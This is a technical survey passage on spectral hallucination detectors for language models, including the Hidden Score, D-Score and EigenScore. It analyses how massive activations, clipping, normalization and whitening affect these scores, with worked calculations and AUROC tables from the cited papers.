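Sriramanan and colleagues wanted a detector that needs only one answer. They feed the prompt and answer through the model as one text of m tokens and collect the m hidden states as the columns of a matrix H. Their Hidden Score is the mean log-determinant of HᵀH.

The printed formula includes every token of the prompt and answer, has no regularizer and subtracts nothing. The hidden states can come from a different model than the one that wrote the answer.

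Sriramanan and colleagues also tried a centred covariance matrix "as used in INSIDE" and saw no noticeable difference. This is the only direct test of centring for any of these four scores, but it provides little evidence about the shared mean, because the feature-centring in INSIDE leaves that mean almost unchanged. Dahlem and colleagues analyse a centred version of the mean log-determinant, so papers that report a "Hidden Score" may not all compute the same quantity.

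The first token of the prompt almost certainly carries massive activations. A standard identity shows how they enter the score. The determinant of a Gram matrix is a product of squared distances:

det(HᵀH) = r₁² · r₂² · … · rₘ²,

where r₁ is the length of the first vector and each later rₜ is the distance from hₜ to the nearest combination of the earlier vectors. The Hidden Score is therefore the average of ln rₜ² over all tokens. Each token counts only for what the tokens before it don't already contain.

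In Llama 2 7B, the first token contributes ln(8.8 million), or about 16, divided by m. An ordinary token whose rₜ² is 500 contributes 6.2 divided by m, so in a text of 300 tokens, the massive activations raise the score by only about 0.03. A later token with massive activations adds less than expected from its size, because its vector is nearly parallel to the first token's.

Ordinary tokens can shift the score more. If all of their hidden states were 5% longer, the score would rise by about 0.1. The prompt also affects the score because its tokens are included in the average, and they differ between questions whether or not the answers are true. This fits the finding by Yeats and colleagues that differences between subjects outweigh differences between correct and wrong answers. Using only the answer tokens would exclude the whole prompt, including the first token.

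### How well the Hidden Score detects errors

The main test used FAVA-Annotation, a collection of language model passages in which people marked the hallucinations. Sriramanan and colleagues chose 167 passages with hallucinations and 167 without. With Llama 2 7B, the Hidden Score reached an AUROC of 0.5844 at layer 20, the best of the 32 layers. Llama 3 8B reached 0.5710 and Vicuna 7B 0.5822. With this many passages, the standard error is about 0.03, so the result is probably slightly better than chance. EigenScore reached 0.5903 on the same data, using extra answers from GPT-3.

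Performance was also very stable across layers. In Llama 2 7B, the massive activations appear in layer 2 and disappear near the final layer, so a score that depended heavily on them should change at those layers. The stability is consistent with the calculation that massive activations hardly affect this score.

The results vary more between types of error. For Llama 2 7B, the AUROC was 0.81 for invented content, 0.68 for wrong names and other entities, 0.63 for unverifiable claims, 0.59 for wrong relations and 0.56 for subjective statements, again with the best layer for each.

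A second FAVA dataset is more revealing because it pairs each original passage with a nearly identical copy in which a language model inserted errors. Both passages answer the same prompt. On 250 such pairs, the Hidden Score fell to 0.5144, while scores based on the model's output probabilities reached 0.74 to 0.77. There are two likely reasons, which the experiment can't separate. The first is that much of the signal in the main test came from differences in length and style, which these pairs mostly lack. The second is that these prompts contain several reference documents, so the answer supplies only a small part of the tokens in the average.

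### D-Score

Raimondi and colleagues also use one hidden state per token of a single text, with no centring. D-Score counts the singular values within a factor τ of the largest, and a count above a chosen limit indicates a hallucination. The paper's introduction reverses the condition σ₁/σᵢ ≤ τ, but the formal definition is clear.

The matrix includes every token from x₁ to x_T, including the first. If x₁ is the start of the model's input, the length of its hidden state sets a lower limit on σ₁ and therefore on the threshold. In Llama 2 7B, that length is about 2,970. If the text also has 300 ordinary tokens, each with a squared length of about 1,000, the count can exceed 1 only if τ is above about 5.4.

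A larger τ avoids this problem but changes what the score measures. When the first token sets σ₁, the count becomes the number of singular values above 2,970/τ. With τ = 100, a direction counts if its squared singular value is at least 880, slightly less than the squared length of one ordinary token.

D-Score is meant to be relative, but a constant first token fixes the threshold for the ordinary tokens. If a text doubles in length and the new tokens have the same directions as the old ones, the ordinary singular values grow by a factor of 1.41, so more of them may pass the threshold even though the spread over directions is unchanged. Without the first token, σ₁ would grow by the same factor and the count would stay constant.

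The threshold also affects the argument for the score. Raimondi and colleagues split the hidden states into a coherent part S and a conflict part C, which contains traces of doubt or counter-evidence. They prove that C adds at least q to the count if it is orthogonal to S, its largest singular value is no larger than that of S, and

σ_q(C) ≥ σ₁(S)/τ.

The first token belongs to S. With τ = 10, each conflict direction would need a singular value of 297. That requires the combined squared length of 88 ordinary tokens, which a few doubtful words could hardly supply.

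None of this proves that the first token dominated the published experiments. If every count had been 1, the AUROC would have been exactly 0.5, and it was higher in all of them:

| Model | FAVA: Hidden Score | FAVA: D-Score | RAGTruth: Hidden Score | RAGTruth: D-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.5844 | 0.6287 | 0.5411 | 0.5730 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.5710 | 0.6698 | 0.5495 | 0.6153 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.5822 | 0.6393 | 0.5193 | 0.6020 |

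RAGTruth tests whether a model's text agrees with the documents it received, and these results are for its summaries. D-Score performs best in all six comparisons. But each figure is for the layer that performed best on the test data, and D-Score has an additional setting, τ. For Llama 3 8B on FAVA, Raimondi and colleagues show that AUROCs are similar across a broad region of layers and values of τ, so the result does not depend on one combination. A fair estimate would still need settings chosen on separate data.

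They also asked each model directly whether the passages contained hallucinations, then dropped the hallucinated passages that the model failed to recognize. For Llama 3 8B, the AUROC of D-Score rose from 0.6698 to 0.7251, which they take as a sign that the score reflects what the model knows. The Hidden Score rose by about the same amount, from 0.5710 to 0.6217. The size of the subset is puzzling. It has 118 passages, but the filter should keep every passage without hallucinations, and the full set should contain 167 of those.

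Raimondi and colleagues suggest centred or normalized matrices as future work, and ask for results by text length. Centring would remove most of the mean that ordinary tokens share, but not the massive first token. Subtracting the average of T tokens only reduces that token's contribution from ‖h₁‖ to

‖h₁‖ · √(1 − 1/T),

which is a reduction of 0.2% for 300 tokens. Leaving the first token out would solve the problem in models where no other token has massive activations. Scaling every token's vector to the same length would limit all such tokens at once.

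### Detectors trained on spectral features

Some newer detectors pass spectral features to a second network, which learns from labelled examples how to combine them rather than using a fixed formula.

*EigenTrack* (2025) tracks the spectrum as the model generates text. At each stage, it computes features from the hidden activations of several layers and feeds the sequence to a recurrent network, which can learn how uncertainty builds up. Some features use random matrix theory, which predicts the eigenvalues of pure noise, so deviations from them indicate structure. AUROCs ranged from 0.82 to 0.94 across language models and models that also process images.

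*Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion* (2026) measures how much each generated token's hidden states vary across layers, instead of comparing tokens or answers. Its features include the determinant of the states' covariance and their circular variance, which depends only on direction. A small transformer takes the features of all tokens, in order, as input and predicts whether the answer is correct. The paper reports that this method, SIVR, consistently outperforms strong baselines, generalizes better and doesn't need a large training set.

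Training the second network changes how outliers affect the score. If a massive activation shifts a feature by the same amount in every text, the network can learn to ignore the shift. It can also learn to use shifts that depend on a text's length or subject, which would raise the AUROC only on similar data. Because the size and position of massive activations differ between models, a network trained on one model's features may not work on another's.

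SIVR has a further peculiarity. It uses generated tokens, so it leaves out the first token of the prompt, but some models have massive activations at later punctuation too. If such a token in Llama 2 7B had the large values in 29 of the 32 layers, their variance across layers would be

(29/32) · (3/32) · 8.8 million ≈ 750,000,

hundreds of times the squared length of an ordinary token. The variance would then mainly register the layers where the massive activations begin and end. Circular variance would be less affected, since it ignores length.

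### The four formulas compared

The last column contains deductions. The developers ran only one relevant test, in which feature-centring made no noticeable difference to the Hidden Score.

| Score | Vectors in the matrix | Layer | Centring | Regularizer | Exposure to outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | Last token of each of ten answers | Middle | Feature-centring | α = 0.001 | Low for the shared vector; a massive last token would raise the score |
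| Effective-rank uncertainty | Last token of each of ten answers | Middle | None | None | Moderate for the shared vector; a massive last token would hide disagreement |
| Hidden Score | All tokens of prompt and answer | Best of all layers | None | None | Low for the first token, shrinking as 1/m; higher for the prompt and the overall scale |
| D-Score | All tokens of the text | Best of all layers | None | None | High if the first token is in the matrix, because it can set the threshold |

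## Clipping extreme activations

Of the four scores, only EigenScore includes a step to limit extreme activations. Chen and colleagues clip the most extreme values near the model's last layer, then compute the score from the middle layer. Clipping raises AUROC by about one percentage point, probably because it makes the sampled answers more varied, not because it makes the covariance matrix cleaner.

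### The algorithm

Chen and colleagues plotted the activations in LLaMA-7B's penultimate layer and saw many extreme values. They suspected that these make the model overconfident, so that it repeats the same wrong answer in every sample and EigenScore misses the error. Their remedy has three steps:

1. Keep a memory bank with the hidden states of 3,000 tokens, and update it as the model processes new text.
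2. For each coordinate i, which they call a neuron, find the limits aᵢ and bᵢ that leave 0.2% of the bank's values below aᵢ and 0.2% above bᵢ.
3. Replace each value hᵢ in the penultimate layer with min(max(hᵢ, aᵢ), bᵢ).

For example, with limits of −3 and 3, clipping changes 40 to 3 and −5 to −3, and leaves 2 unchanged.

The choice of 0.2% follows the three-sigma rule, by which about 99.7% of normally distributed values lie within three standard deviations of the mean. LLaMA-7B's hidden states have 4,096 coordinates, so clipping 0.4% of all values changes about 16 entries per token on average. Massive activations are much rarer, so the procedure mostly clips values in the ordinary tails of each coordinate's distribution.

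### Origin in out-of-distribution detection

The idea of clipping extreme activations comes from image classification. In *ReAct*, Sun, Guo and Li (2021) sought to detect out-of-distribution images, which are unlike those a classifier was trained on. Classifiers often make overconfident predictions for such images. In a ResNet-50 network trained on ImageNet photos, these images produced uneven activations in the penultimate layer, with sharp peaks in a few units. The classifier computes its output from these activations as Wᵀh + b, so the peaks can lead to a confident prediction.

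ReAct replaces every activation h with min(h, c) before computing the output. It uses the same upper limit c for all units, set at a percentile of the activations on familiar images. The table shows the effect of different percentiles, averaged over four collections of unfamiliar images. The false positive rate is the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones.

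| Percentile for c | False positive rate | AUROC | Accuracy on familiar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 58.4% | 0.862 | 75.1% |
| 99 | 44.6% | 0.905 | 75.1% |
| 90 | 31.4% | 0.930 | 73.8% |
| 80 | 41.5% | 0.895 | 71.9% |
| 65 | 74.6% | 0.741 | 67.1% |

Clipping the top 10% of activations nearly halves the false positive rate, but clipping the top 35% makes detection worse than no clipping. Sun, Guo and Li explain the benefit with a model in which unfamiliar images have more variable and more skewed activations, so an upper limit lowers their average activation more than that of familiar images. *Feature Clipping for Uncertainty Calibration* (2024) makes a similar theoretical argument that clipping removes more information from inputs with high-variance features, and so lowers the network's confidence on inputs where its predictions tend to be poorly calibrated.

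Both explanations concern a network's output, and the three detection scores that ReAct improved are all computed from that output. Sun, Guo and Li describe a fourth, the Mahalanobis score, as "less compatible" with ReAct because it uses the features themselves. EigenScore also uses features, so ReAct's success gives little reason to expect clipping to improve a covariance matrix.

### What limits per coordinate can remove

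Chen and colleagues clip at both ends and set separate limits for each coordinate. The separate limits preserve the large values of outlier dimensions. For example, if a coordinate's values are normally distributed with a mean of 180 and a standard deviation of 1, its limits are about 177.1 and 182.9, so it stays close to 180 at every token. ReAct's single limit would reduce it to c.

Clipping a normal distribution at these percentiles also lowers its variance by only 0.7%, so a coordinate with a variance of 100 would still have 99.3. Real activations can have heavier tails, which makes the reduction larger. But because the limits come from each coordinate's own values, clipping cannot make a coordinate small if it is large for most tokens, and it barely changes the mean vector that all tokens share.

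Whether they remove a massive activation depends on how common such activations are in the bank. Since 0.2% of 3,000 is six, about six values lie outside each limit. Consider the coordinate that reaches about 2,557 at the first token in Llama 2 7B, and suppose the bank holds every token of the texts it draws on:

- If the texts are 1,000 tokens long, the bank contains three first tokens. The upper limit falls among the ordinary values, and clipping removes the massive activation.
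- If the texts are 100 tokens long, the bank contains 30 first tokens. The upper limit falls among the massive values themselves, at about 2,675 if they vary by 5.5%. A value of 2,557 passes unchanged.

Clipping removes massive activations only if they occur less often than about once per 500 tokens. If the bank holds only answer tokens, the first token of the prompt no longer matters, but punctuation might in a model such as Mistral 7B. Suppose each answer is ten tokens long. If most answers end in a full stop with a massive activation, the rate is about one token in ten and clipping leaves these activations unchanged. If only one answer in a hundred ends that way, the rate is one in 1,000 and clipping removes them.

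The effect of clipping also depends on the layer. Zeroing massive activations where they first appear can ruin a model's predictions, but by the penultimate layer almost all blocks have already used them. In many models the late blocks have also begun to cancel them, so there may be little left to clip.

### The ablation

Chen and colleagues compared three detection scores with and without clipping, on CoQA and Natural Questions (NQ). The models were LLaMA-7B and OPT-6.7B, an older model from Meta. Besides EigenScore, they tested length-normalized entropy and lexical similarity. Length-normalized entropy is

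−(1/K) Σₖ (1/Tₖ) Σₜ ln p(yₖₜ),

where K is the number of sampled answers, Tₖ is the length of answer k and p(yₖₜ) is the probability the model gave to its t-th token. It is high when the model gives low probabilities to the tokens it writes. Lexical similarity is the word-overlap method mentioned earlier. The table gives the AUROC without and with clipping.

| Score | LLaMA-7B, CoQA | LLaMA-7B, NQ | OPT-6.7B, CoQA | OPT-6.7B, NQ |
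|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.793 → 0.804 | 0.759 → 0.765 | 0.753 → 0.765 | 0.771 → 0.779 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.687 → 0.700 | 0.728 → 0.734 | 0.614 → 0.626 | 0.740 → 0.748 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.748 → 0.766 | 0.738 → 0.748 | 0.712 → 0.726 | 0.715 → 0.724 |

All twelve comparisons favour clipping, with AUROC gains between 0.006 and 0.018. The results have no error bars, but with 7,983 questions in CoQA and 3,610 in NQ, the standard error of a single AUROC is probably between 0.005 and 0.01, so the individual gains are small relative to the noise. The consistent direction is better evidence, though the comparisons are not independent because the three scores evaluate answers to the same questions.

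Chen and colleagues also measured the correlation between EigenScore and answer quality. On CoQA, clipping raised the correlation from 0.489 to 0.508 for LLaMA-7B and from 0.431 to 0.456 for OPT-6.7B. On NQ, it stayed at 0.383 for LLaMA-7B and rose from 0.322 to 0.335 for OPT-6.7B.

The benefit depends on where the limits come from. A second experiment with LLaMA-7B compared the memory bank with two alternatives:

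| Source of the limits | CoQA | NQ |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 0.793 | 0.759 |
| Current input only | 0.781 | 0.748 |
| A batch of inputs, computed in advance | 0.799 | 0.753 |
| Memory bank | 0.804 | 0.765 |

Clipping with limits computed from the current input made detection worse than no clipping on both datasets, while limits computed in advance helped on one and hurt on the other. Chen and colleagues point out that limits from a single input are risky because activations differ a lot between samples. The choice of limits moves the AUROC by up to 0.023, about twice the gain from clipping with the memory bank. A drawback of the bank is that its contents change during testing, so the score for a question can depend on which questions came before it.

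Clipping also affects the comparison between methods. The main results use clipping for EigenScore but not for lexical similarity. For LLaMA-7B on CoQA, EigenScore leads by 0.056 in that comparison, 0.038 if both methods use clipping, and 0.045 if neither does.

### Why the gain need not come from the covariance

In all four columns, clipping improves EigenScore no more than it improves length-normalized entropy and less than it improves lexical similarity, though neither of those scores uses a covariance matrix. If clipping worked mainly by cleaning the covariance matrix, EigenScore should gain the most. EigenScore's higher starting point may leave it less room to improve, but that can't explain why the other two scores improve at all. Lexical similarity depends only on the wording of the answers, so clipping can change it only by changing what the model writes.

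A transformer computes its middle layer before its penultimate layer, and attention gives later tokens access to earlier ones only through states at the same depth. Clipping the penultimate layer therefore cannot change the middle-layer hidden state of a given text, but it can change the model's next-token probabilities and thus the text it generates. If the program follows the published description, clipping affects EigenScore only through the sampled answers.

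Clipping could raise the EigenScore by making the sampled answers more varied. A model divides its output values, called logits, by a temperature before turning them into probabilities, and Chen and colleagues set this temperature to 0.5. Suppose two tokens compete to start the answer and their logits differ by 2. The more likely token has a probability of 0.98, and all ten samples start with it 83% of the time. If clipping reduces the difference to 1, the probability falls to 0.88, and all ten samples start with that token only 28% of the time. Each new wording then lifts another eigenvalue above the floor of 0.001, which raises the EigenScore.

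Chen and colleagues' own examples show the answers changing:

| Question | Ten answers without clipping | Ten answers with clipping | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five wine-producing states | California (10) | California (5), Washington (2), New York (2), Michigan (1) | −2.42 → −1.32 |
| Singer on "The Great Gig in the Sky" | Freddie Mercury (10) | Freddie Mercury (9), Claire Torry (1) | −2.63 → −2.38 |
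| Who you are in *Assassin's Creed 4* | Edward Kenway (10) | Edward Kenway (4), Connor (4), Ezio (1), Alexander Hamilton (1) | −2.67 → −1.68 |

In the second example, the single new answer is nearly correct (the singer was Clare Torry), and it raises exactly one more eigenvalue above the floor. The score is still below −1.74, the cutoff above which the detector reports a hallucination in these examples. The other two scores are above it, and Chen and colleagues count both as hallucinations that clipping helped to detect.

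Those two successes are doubtful. Edward Kenway is the main character of *Assassin's Creed 4*, but the dataset's reference answer is "third-person perspective". California is the largest wine producer among the US states, but the reference answer is "Washington". In both cases, clipping made the model less consistent about an answer that was right or at least defensible, and this counted as a correct detection only because the reference answer was faulty.

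More varied answers raise the scores of both true and false answers, so they improve the AUROC only if false answers change more. As evidence that they do, Chen and colleagues give four questions that the model got wrong according to the references. The answers hardly varied on the two questions whose hidden states averaged 15 and 13 extreme values, but differed on the two that averaged 2 and 3. If "extreme" means beyond the clipping limits, the expected average is about 16, so the first two questions are not unusual. The examples also include no correct answers for comparison. The ablation is better evidence, but it shows a small effect.

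A higher sampling temperature also makes answers more varied, and Chen and colleagues found that detection depends strongly on temperature. The ablation doesn't test whether a slightly higher temperature without clipping would give the same gain. That comparison would show whether extreme values carry any special information, because raising the temperature flattens the probabilities for every question, whereas clipping could act more on questions with many extreme values.

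### Clipping in later detectors

Later implementations of EigenScore mostly omit clipping. LM-Polygraph computes the covariance directly from the middle-layer embeddings it receives. *OpenHalDet* averages the hidden states of each answer's tokens, by default at the last layer, and describes no clipping step. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (2025) also describes no clipping step and uses the last token at layer 16. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) uses the last token at the final block.

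These differences in layer and token probably matter more than the missing clipping, because EigenScore works much worse at the final layers than at the middle ones. EigenScore's poor performance in a later comparison is therefore weak evidence that clipping is necessary.

No published hallucination detector appears to clip or mask the hidden states used to compute the covariance matrix. The description of *EigenTrack* mentions no such step, and Raimondi and colleagues define D-Score on unmodified states. To test the effect of clipping on EigenScore directly, one could sample the answers once and compute the score with and without clipping their middle-layer states. Because the answers would be the same, any difference in the score would come from the change to the covariance matrix.

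D-Score would be a more sensitive test, since a massive first token can set its threshold. But limits of 0.2% might not clip that token. If the bank holds texts of 300 tokens, it contains ten first tokens, and the upper limit cuts off only six values. Limits of 0.5% would exclude about 15 values at each end and bring the first token down to an ordinary size.

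## Normalizing, removing components and whitening

The corrections in the table below, which range from mild to strong, change the hidden states used to compute the covariance matrix, whereas clipping in EigenScore changes a layer that the matrix does not use. They all act on the detector's copy of the hidden states, so they can't damage the model's predictions.

| Correction | Formula | What it removes | What it leaves |
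|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out tokens | Delete columns of H | Massive activations at those tokens | Shared mean, outlier dimensions |
| Unit length | h / ‖h‖ | Differences in length | All directions, including a shared one |
| Standardization | (hᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ | Large means and variances of single coordinates | Correlations between coordinates |
| Component removal | (I − UUᵀ)(h − μ) | The mean and the D directions of highest variance | Unequal variance in the other directions |
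| Whitening | Σ^(−1/2)(h − μ) | The mean, unequal variance and all correlations | Differences between the scored vectors and the reference data |

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of a reference sample, σᵢ is the standard deviation of coordinate i, and the columns of U are the D highest-variance directions.

### Leaving out tokens

Leaving out a token deletes one row and one column of the Gram matrix and divides its determinant by r², where r is the distance from the deleted vector to the nearest linear combination of the others. In the earlier example of nine ordinary tokens and one very long one, deleting the long token restores the original nine eigenvalues exactly.

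Deleting only the first token is not always enough. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that when a start marker precedes the text in Llama 2 7B, the marker takes over the first word's massive activations, but the first full stop keeps its own. Owen and colleagues found that the start marker also matters in Google's Gemma models, to a degree that varies with generation and size. Instead of using a separate list of tokens for each model, a detector could drop tokens based on the length of their hidden states, for example those more than ten times the median length.

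Some detectors keep only the answer tokens. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) gives a separate model the retrieved documents, the question and the finished response, then averages that model's middle-layer hidden states over the response tokens. A classifier trained on these averages predicts whether the documents support the response. The method drops the other tokens because faithful and unfaithful responses to the same documents share them. The same reasoning applies to the Hidden Score, which includes the prompt tokens.

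Averaging over tokens does not remove a massive activation within the answer. If one of 100 tokens has a hidden state of length 2,970, as in Llama 2 7B, it contributes a component of length about 30 to the average, which is roughly the length of an ordinary hidden state. *OpenHalDet* averages over answer tokens before computing EigenScore, so this can affect its scores in models with massive activations at punctuation.

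### Scaling to unit length

Dividing each vector by its length makes the Gram matrix a matrix of cosine similarities, so a massive token counts no more than any other. In the example with ten perpendicular tokens, all eigenvalues become 1 and the effective rank rises from 1.6 to 10.

Scaling each hidden state to unit length divides the determinant by the product of the squared lengths, so the mean log-determinant falls by the average of ln ‖hᵢ‖². The Hidden Score then doesn't change when all of a text's hidden states are slightly longer.

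However, after scaling, a second massive token lowers the log-determinant more than an ordinary token does. In Llama 2 7B, such a token has a squared length of about 870,000, of which perhaps 1,000 lies outside the direction of the first one. Before scaling, it therefore adds about as much to the log-determinant as an ordinary token. After scaling, the part outside that direction is only about 0.001, so the token contributes its logarithm, −6.8, while an ordinary token with half of its squared length in new directions contributes −0.7. In a ten-token matrix, replacing the ordinary token with the massive one would lower the mean log-determinant by about 0.6.

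Scaling vectors to unit length does not help when one coordinate dominates every vector. Suppose every vector has the value c in that coordinate and a remaining part of length r. Every vector then has length √(c² + r²), so the scaling divides the whole Gram matrix by c² + r². Each eigenvalue keeps its share of the total, so matrix entropy, effective rank and the count do not change.

This holds approximately even if the remaining parts differ in length. In the last layer of XLNet, the dominant coordinate contributes about 32,400 to a vector's squared length and the others together contribute about 460. Doubling the others' contribution lengthens the vector by only 0.7%. Scaling the original vector to unit length leaves the dominant coordinate with the same 98.6% of the squared length.

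In *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations*, Sajjad, Alam and colleagues (2021) compared several corrections on BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and GPT-2. They represented each word by its average vector over 50 to 200 sentences and tested these vectors on word similarity and analogies. To their surprise, scaling the vectors to unit length before averaging changed nothing. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on vector length, so scaling could affect the similarity tests only by changing how much each sentence counts in the average.

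### Standardizing each coordinate

Standardization gives an outlier dimension the same variance as any other coordinate. It improved the match with human similarity ratings in nearly every layer that Timkey and van Schijndel tested.

Sajjad and colleagues found much the same, except in the lower layers of BERT and the last two layers of RoBERTa. The higher layers improved most. Standardization also helped substantially on sentence classification, where they fed the vectors to a separate network. Rescaling each coordinate to the range from 0 to 1 gave worse results on the word tests than no correction. This may be because the scale then depends only on the two most extreme values and the mean is not zero.

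How much standardization shrinks massive activations depends on whether the reference sample includes tokens that have them. Suppose one token in 1,000 has the value 2,557 in a coordinate where ordinary values are around 0.5. If the sample includes such tokens, the coordinate's standard deviation is about 81, and standardization reduces the massive value to about 32. In general, a spike that occurs in a small fraction p of tokens becomes about 1/√p, whatever its original size. If the sample leaves these tokens out, the standard deviation is about 0.5 and the massive value becomes about 5,100, so it dominates as much as before.

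Standardization does not remove a dominant direction that involves many coordinates. If 4,096 standardized coordinates all have a correlation of 0.05 with one another, the largest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix is

1 + 4,095 · 0.05 = 206,

and every other eigenvalue is 0.95.

A detector must also use means and standard deviations computed from other texts, not from the answers it is scoring. If it standardized ten sampled answers by their own statistics, every coordinate would have variance 1 whether the answers differed a little or a lot. Coordinates that barely vary would count as much as the rest, and ten identical answers would cause division by zero.

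Detectors that train a classifier have a separate reason to standardize. Rathmayr and colleagues use L2 regularization, which penalizes large weights. A high-variance coordinate can influence the prediction with only a small weight, so it incurs little penalty unless all coordinates have the same scale.

### Removing the top components

Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, studied older models that assign each word a single vector. These vectors shared a mean about a quarter to a half as long as the average vector, and a few directions held much of the remaining variance. Their correction has three steps:

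1. Subtract the mean μ from every vector.
2. Find the principal components u₁, u₂, …, which are the directions of highest variance in decreasing order.
3. Remove each vector's component along the first D of them.

"All-but-the-Top" suggests setting D, the number of top components removed, near d/100, where d is the vector dimension. On seven word-similarity datasets, the correction raised the rank correlation with human ratings by an average of 1.7 points. GloVe gained most on rare words, rising from 46.4 to 52.0, but fell from 77.0 to 74.4 on one small dataset. The top components encoded much of a word's frequency. Sajjad and colleagues later found that removing components also works for hidden states, and that combining it with standardization gave the best results on the word tests.

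The printed algorithm subtracts (uᵢᵀv)uᵢ, using the original vector v instead of the centred one. Every resulting vector then has the same component along uᵢ, −uᵢᵀμ, so part of the shared mean comes back with the opposite sign. This matters for uncentred spectral scores, and using v − μ in the projection avoids it.

Removing one component may be enough to remove massive activations. In Llama 2 7B, the massive values in the two coordinates keep a nearly fixed ratio, so they lie along one direction. If one in a thousand reference tokens has these values, the variance along that direction is about 8,800, compared with about 1,000 for all ordinary variation together, so the method would remove that direction first.

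Estimating the principal components from the same answers being scored can remove the disagreement the score is meant to measure. Suppose a model gives one answer five times and a different answer five times, with identical wording within each group. The two groups differ along a single direction, which is the first principal component, and removing it makes all ten answers look identical. The rule D = d/100 would remove 41 directions when d = 4,096, but ten centred answers span at most nine, so the rule would remove all variation between them.

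Mu and Viswanath remove the top components, whereas Rathmayr and colleagues standardize, keep the top 512 components and discard the rest. This reduces the gap between training and test AUROC from 0.087–0.202 to about 0.01. Removing a dominant but useless direction can help a fixed spectral formula more than it helps their classifier, because only their classifier can learn to give that direction a small weight.

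### Full whitening

Whitening makes the variance of the reference data 1 in every direction. Su, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Whitening Sentence Representations for Better Semantics and Faster Retrieval*, write the covariance matrix as Σ = UΛUᵀ, where U now holds all the principal components and Λ is the diagonal matrix of their variances. For a row vector x, the whitened vector is

x̃ = (x − μ)W, with W = UΛ^(−1/2).

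The new covariance matrix is

WᵀΣW = Λ^(−1/2)Uᵀ · UΛUᵀ · UΛ^(−1/2) = I.

Whitening rotates the data onto the principal components and divides each component by its standard deviation. A variant called ZCA whitening then rotates the data back, which gives the formula in the opening table. Rotations preserve inner products, so both versions have the same Gram matrix and the same spectral scores.

Su and colleagues tested whitening on BERT sentence vectors. They report the Spearman correlation, times 100, between the cosine similarities of sentence pairs and human ratings. They estimated μ and Σ from either a separate corpus or the unlabelled sentences of the test dataset. The last column gives results with only the 256 highest-variance components kept.

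| Dataset | No correction | Separate corpus | Same dataset | Same dataset, 256 components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS benchmark | 59.0 | 68.2 | 71.3 | 71.4 |
| STS 2012 | 57.9 | 61.7 | 63.6 | 63.9 |
| STS 2013 | 62.0 | 65.7 | 73.0 | 73.8 |
| STS 2016 | 69.8 | 73.1 | 72.2 | 74.4 |
| SICK-R | 63.8 | 63.6 | 60.6 | 62.2 |

Whitening helps on most datasets but hurts on SICK-R, even when its parameters are computed from SICK-R's own sentences. In the last column, keeping 256 of the 768 components is slightly better than keeping all of them, which suggests that the low-variance directions contain more noise than meaning. These datasets test similarity, however, and whitening can affect a spectral score very differently.

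### Whitening a matrix with its own covariance

If a detector whitens the vectors it is scoring with their own covariance matrix, it destroys the score. Let H hold m sample-centred vectors and have rank r. Its singular value decomposition, without the zero singular values, is H = USVᵀ. The columns of U and V are perpendicular unit vectors, and S is the diagonal matrix of the r singular values. The covariance matrix is

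C = HHᵀ/m = US²Uᵀ/m.

Whitening within the directions that the data occupy means multiplying by √m S⁻¹Uᵀ. This turns H into

√m S⁻¹Uᵀ · USVᵀ = √m Vᵀ.

The Gram matrix of the whitened vectors is therefore mVVᵀ. Since VVᵀ projects onto r perpendicular directions, it has r eigenvalues of 1 and m − r of 0, so every nonzero eigenvalue of the Gram matrix is m.

The singular values have disappeared. Matrix entropy is now ln r, while effective rank and the count are both r. The mean log-determinant with the regularizer is

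[r ln(m + α) + (m − r) ln α] / m,

which also depends only on r, m and α. For ten sampled answers, r is usually one less than the number of different wordings, so EigenScore would become purely a count of different strings. For the tokens of a single text, r is usually m − 1, and every score would measure only the length of the text.

### Whitening with a fixed map

The alternative is to fit the whitening once on reference data and apply it to every answer. This avoids the collapse, but it can't improve a log-determinant score if the covariance matrix has full rank.

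Let A be any invertible d × d matrix, such as Σ^(−1/2). Replacing each vector h by A(h − μ) changes an answer's covariance matrix from C to ACAᵀ. The determinant of a product is the product of the determinants, so

ln det(ACAᵀ) = ln det C + 2 ln |det A|.

The last term is the same for every answer, so it shifts all scores equally and leaves their order and AUROC unchanged. Standardization is a special case in which A is diagonal. The result doesn't cover unit-length scaling, because the scaling factor differs between vectors, or component removal, because the map has no inverse.

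The other statistics have no such protection. Suppose one answer has variances of 100 and 1 in two directions, another has 4 and 4, and whitening divides the first variance by 100:

| | Answer A, before | Answer B, before | Answer A, after | Answer B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variances | 100 and 1 | 4 and 4 | 1 and 1 | 0.04 and 4 |
| Log-determinant | 4.61 | 2.77 | 0.00 | −1.83 |
| Matrix entropy | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.06 |

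The log-determinant of A exceeds that of B by 1.83 both before and after whitening, but the order by matrix entropy reverses.

The published scores use too few vectors to meet the full-rank condition. A sample-centred covariance matrix in 4,096 dimensions needs at least 4,097 vectors to have full rank. EigenScore uses ten, and the Hidden Score uses one per token.

With fewer vectors, the effect of whitening depends on the directions they occupy. Let the columns of Q be perpendicular unit vectors that span the columns of H, so that H = QR for some square matrix R. Then

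det(HᵀAᵀAH) = det(R)² · det(QᵀAᵀAQ) = det(HᵀH) · det(QᵀAᵀAQ).

The last factor differs between answers because Q does. In the simplest case, with one vector in two dimensions, (10, 0) has a squared length of 100 and (0, 2) has a squared length of 4. If whitening divides the first coordinate by 10, these become 1 and 4, and the order reverses. Whitening raises the scores of answers whose differences lie in directions where the reference data vary little.

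A regularizer such as EigenScore's α = 0.001 breaks the result even at full rank. After whitening with A = Σ^(−1/2),

det(ACAᵀ + αI) = det(A)² · det(C + αΣ).

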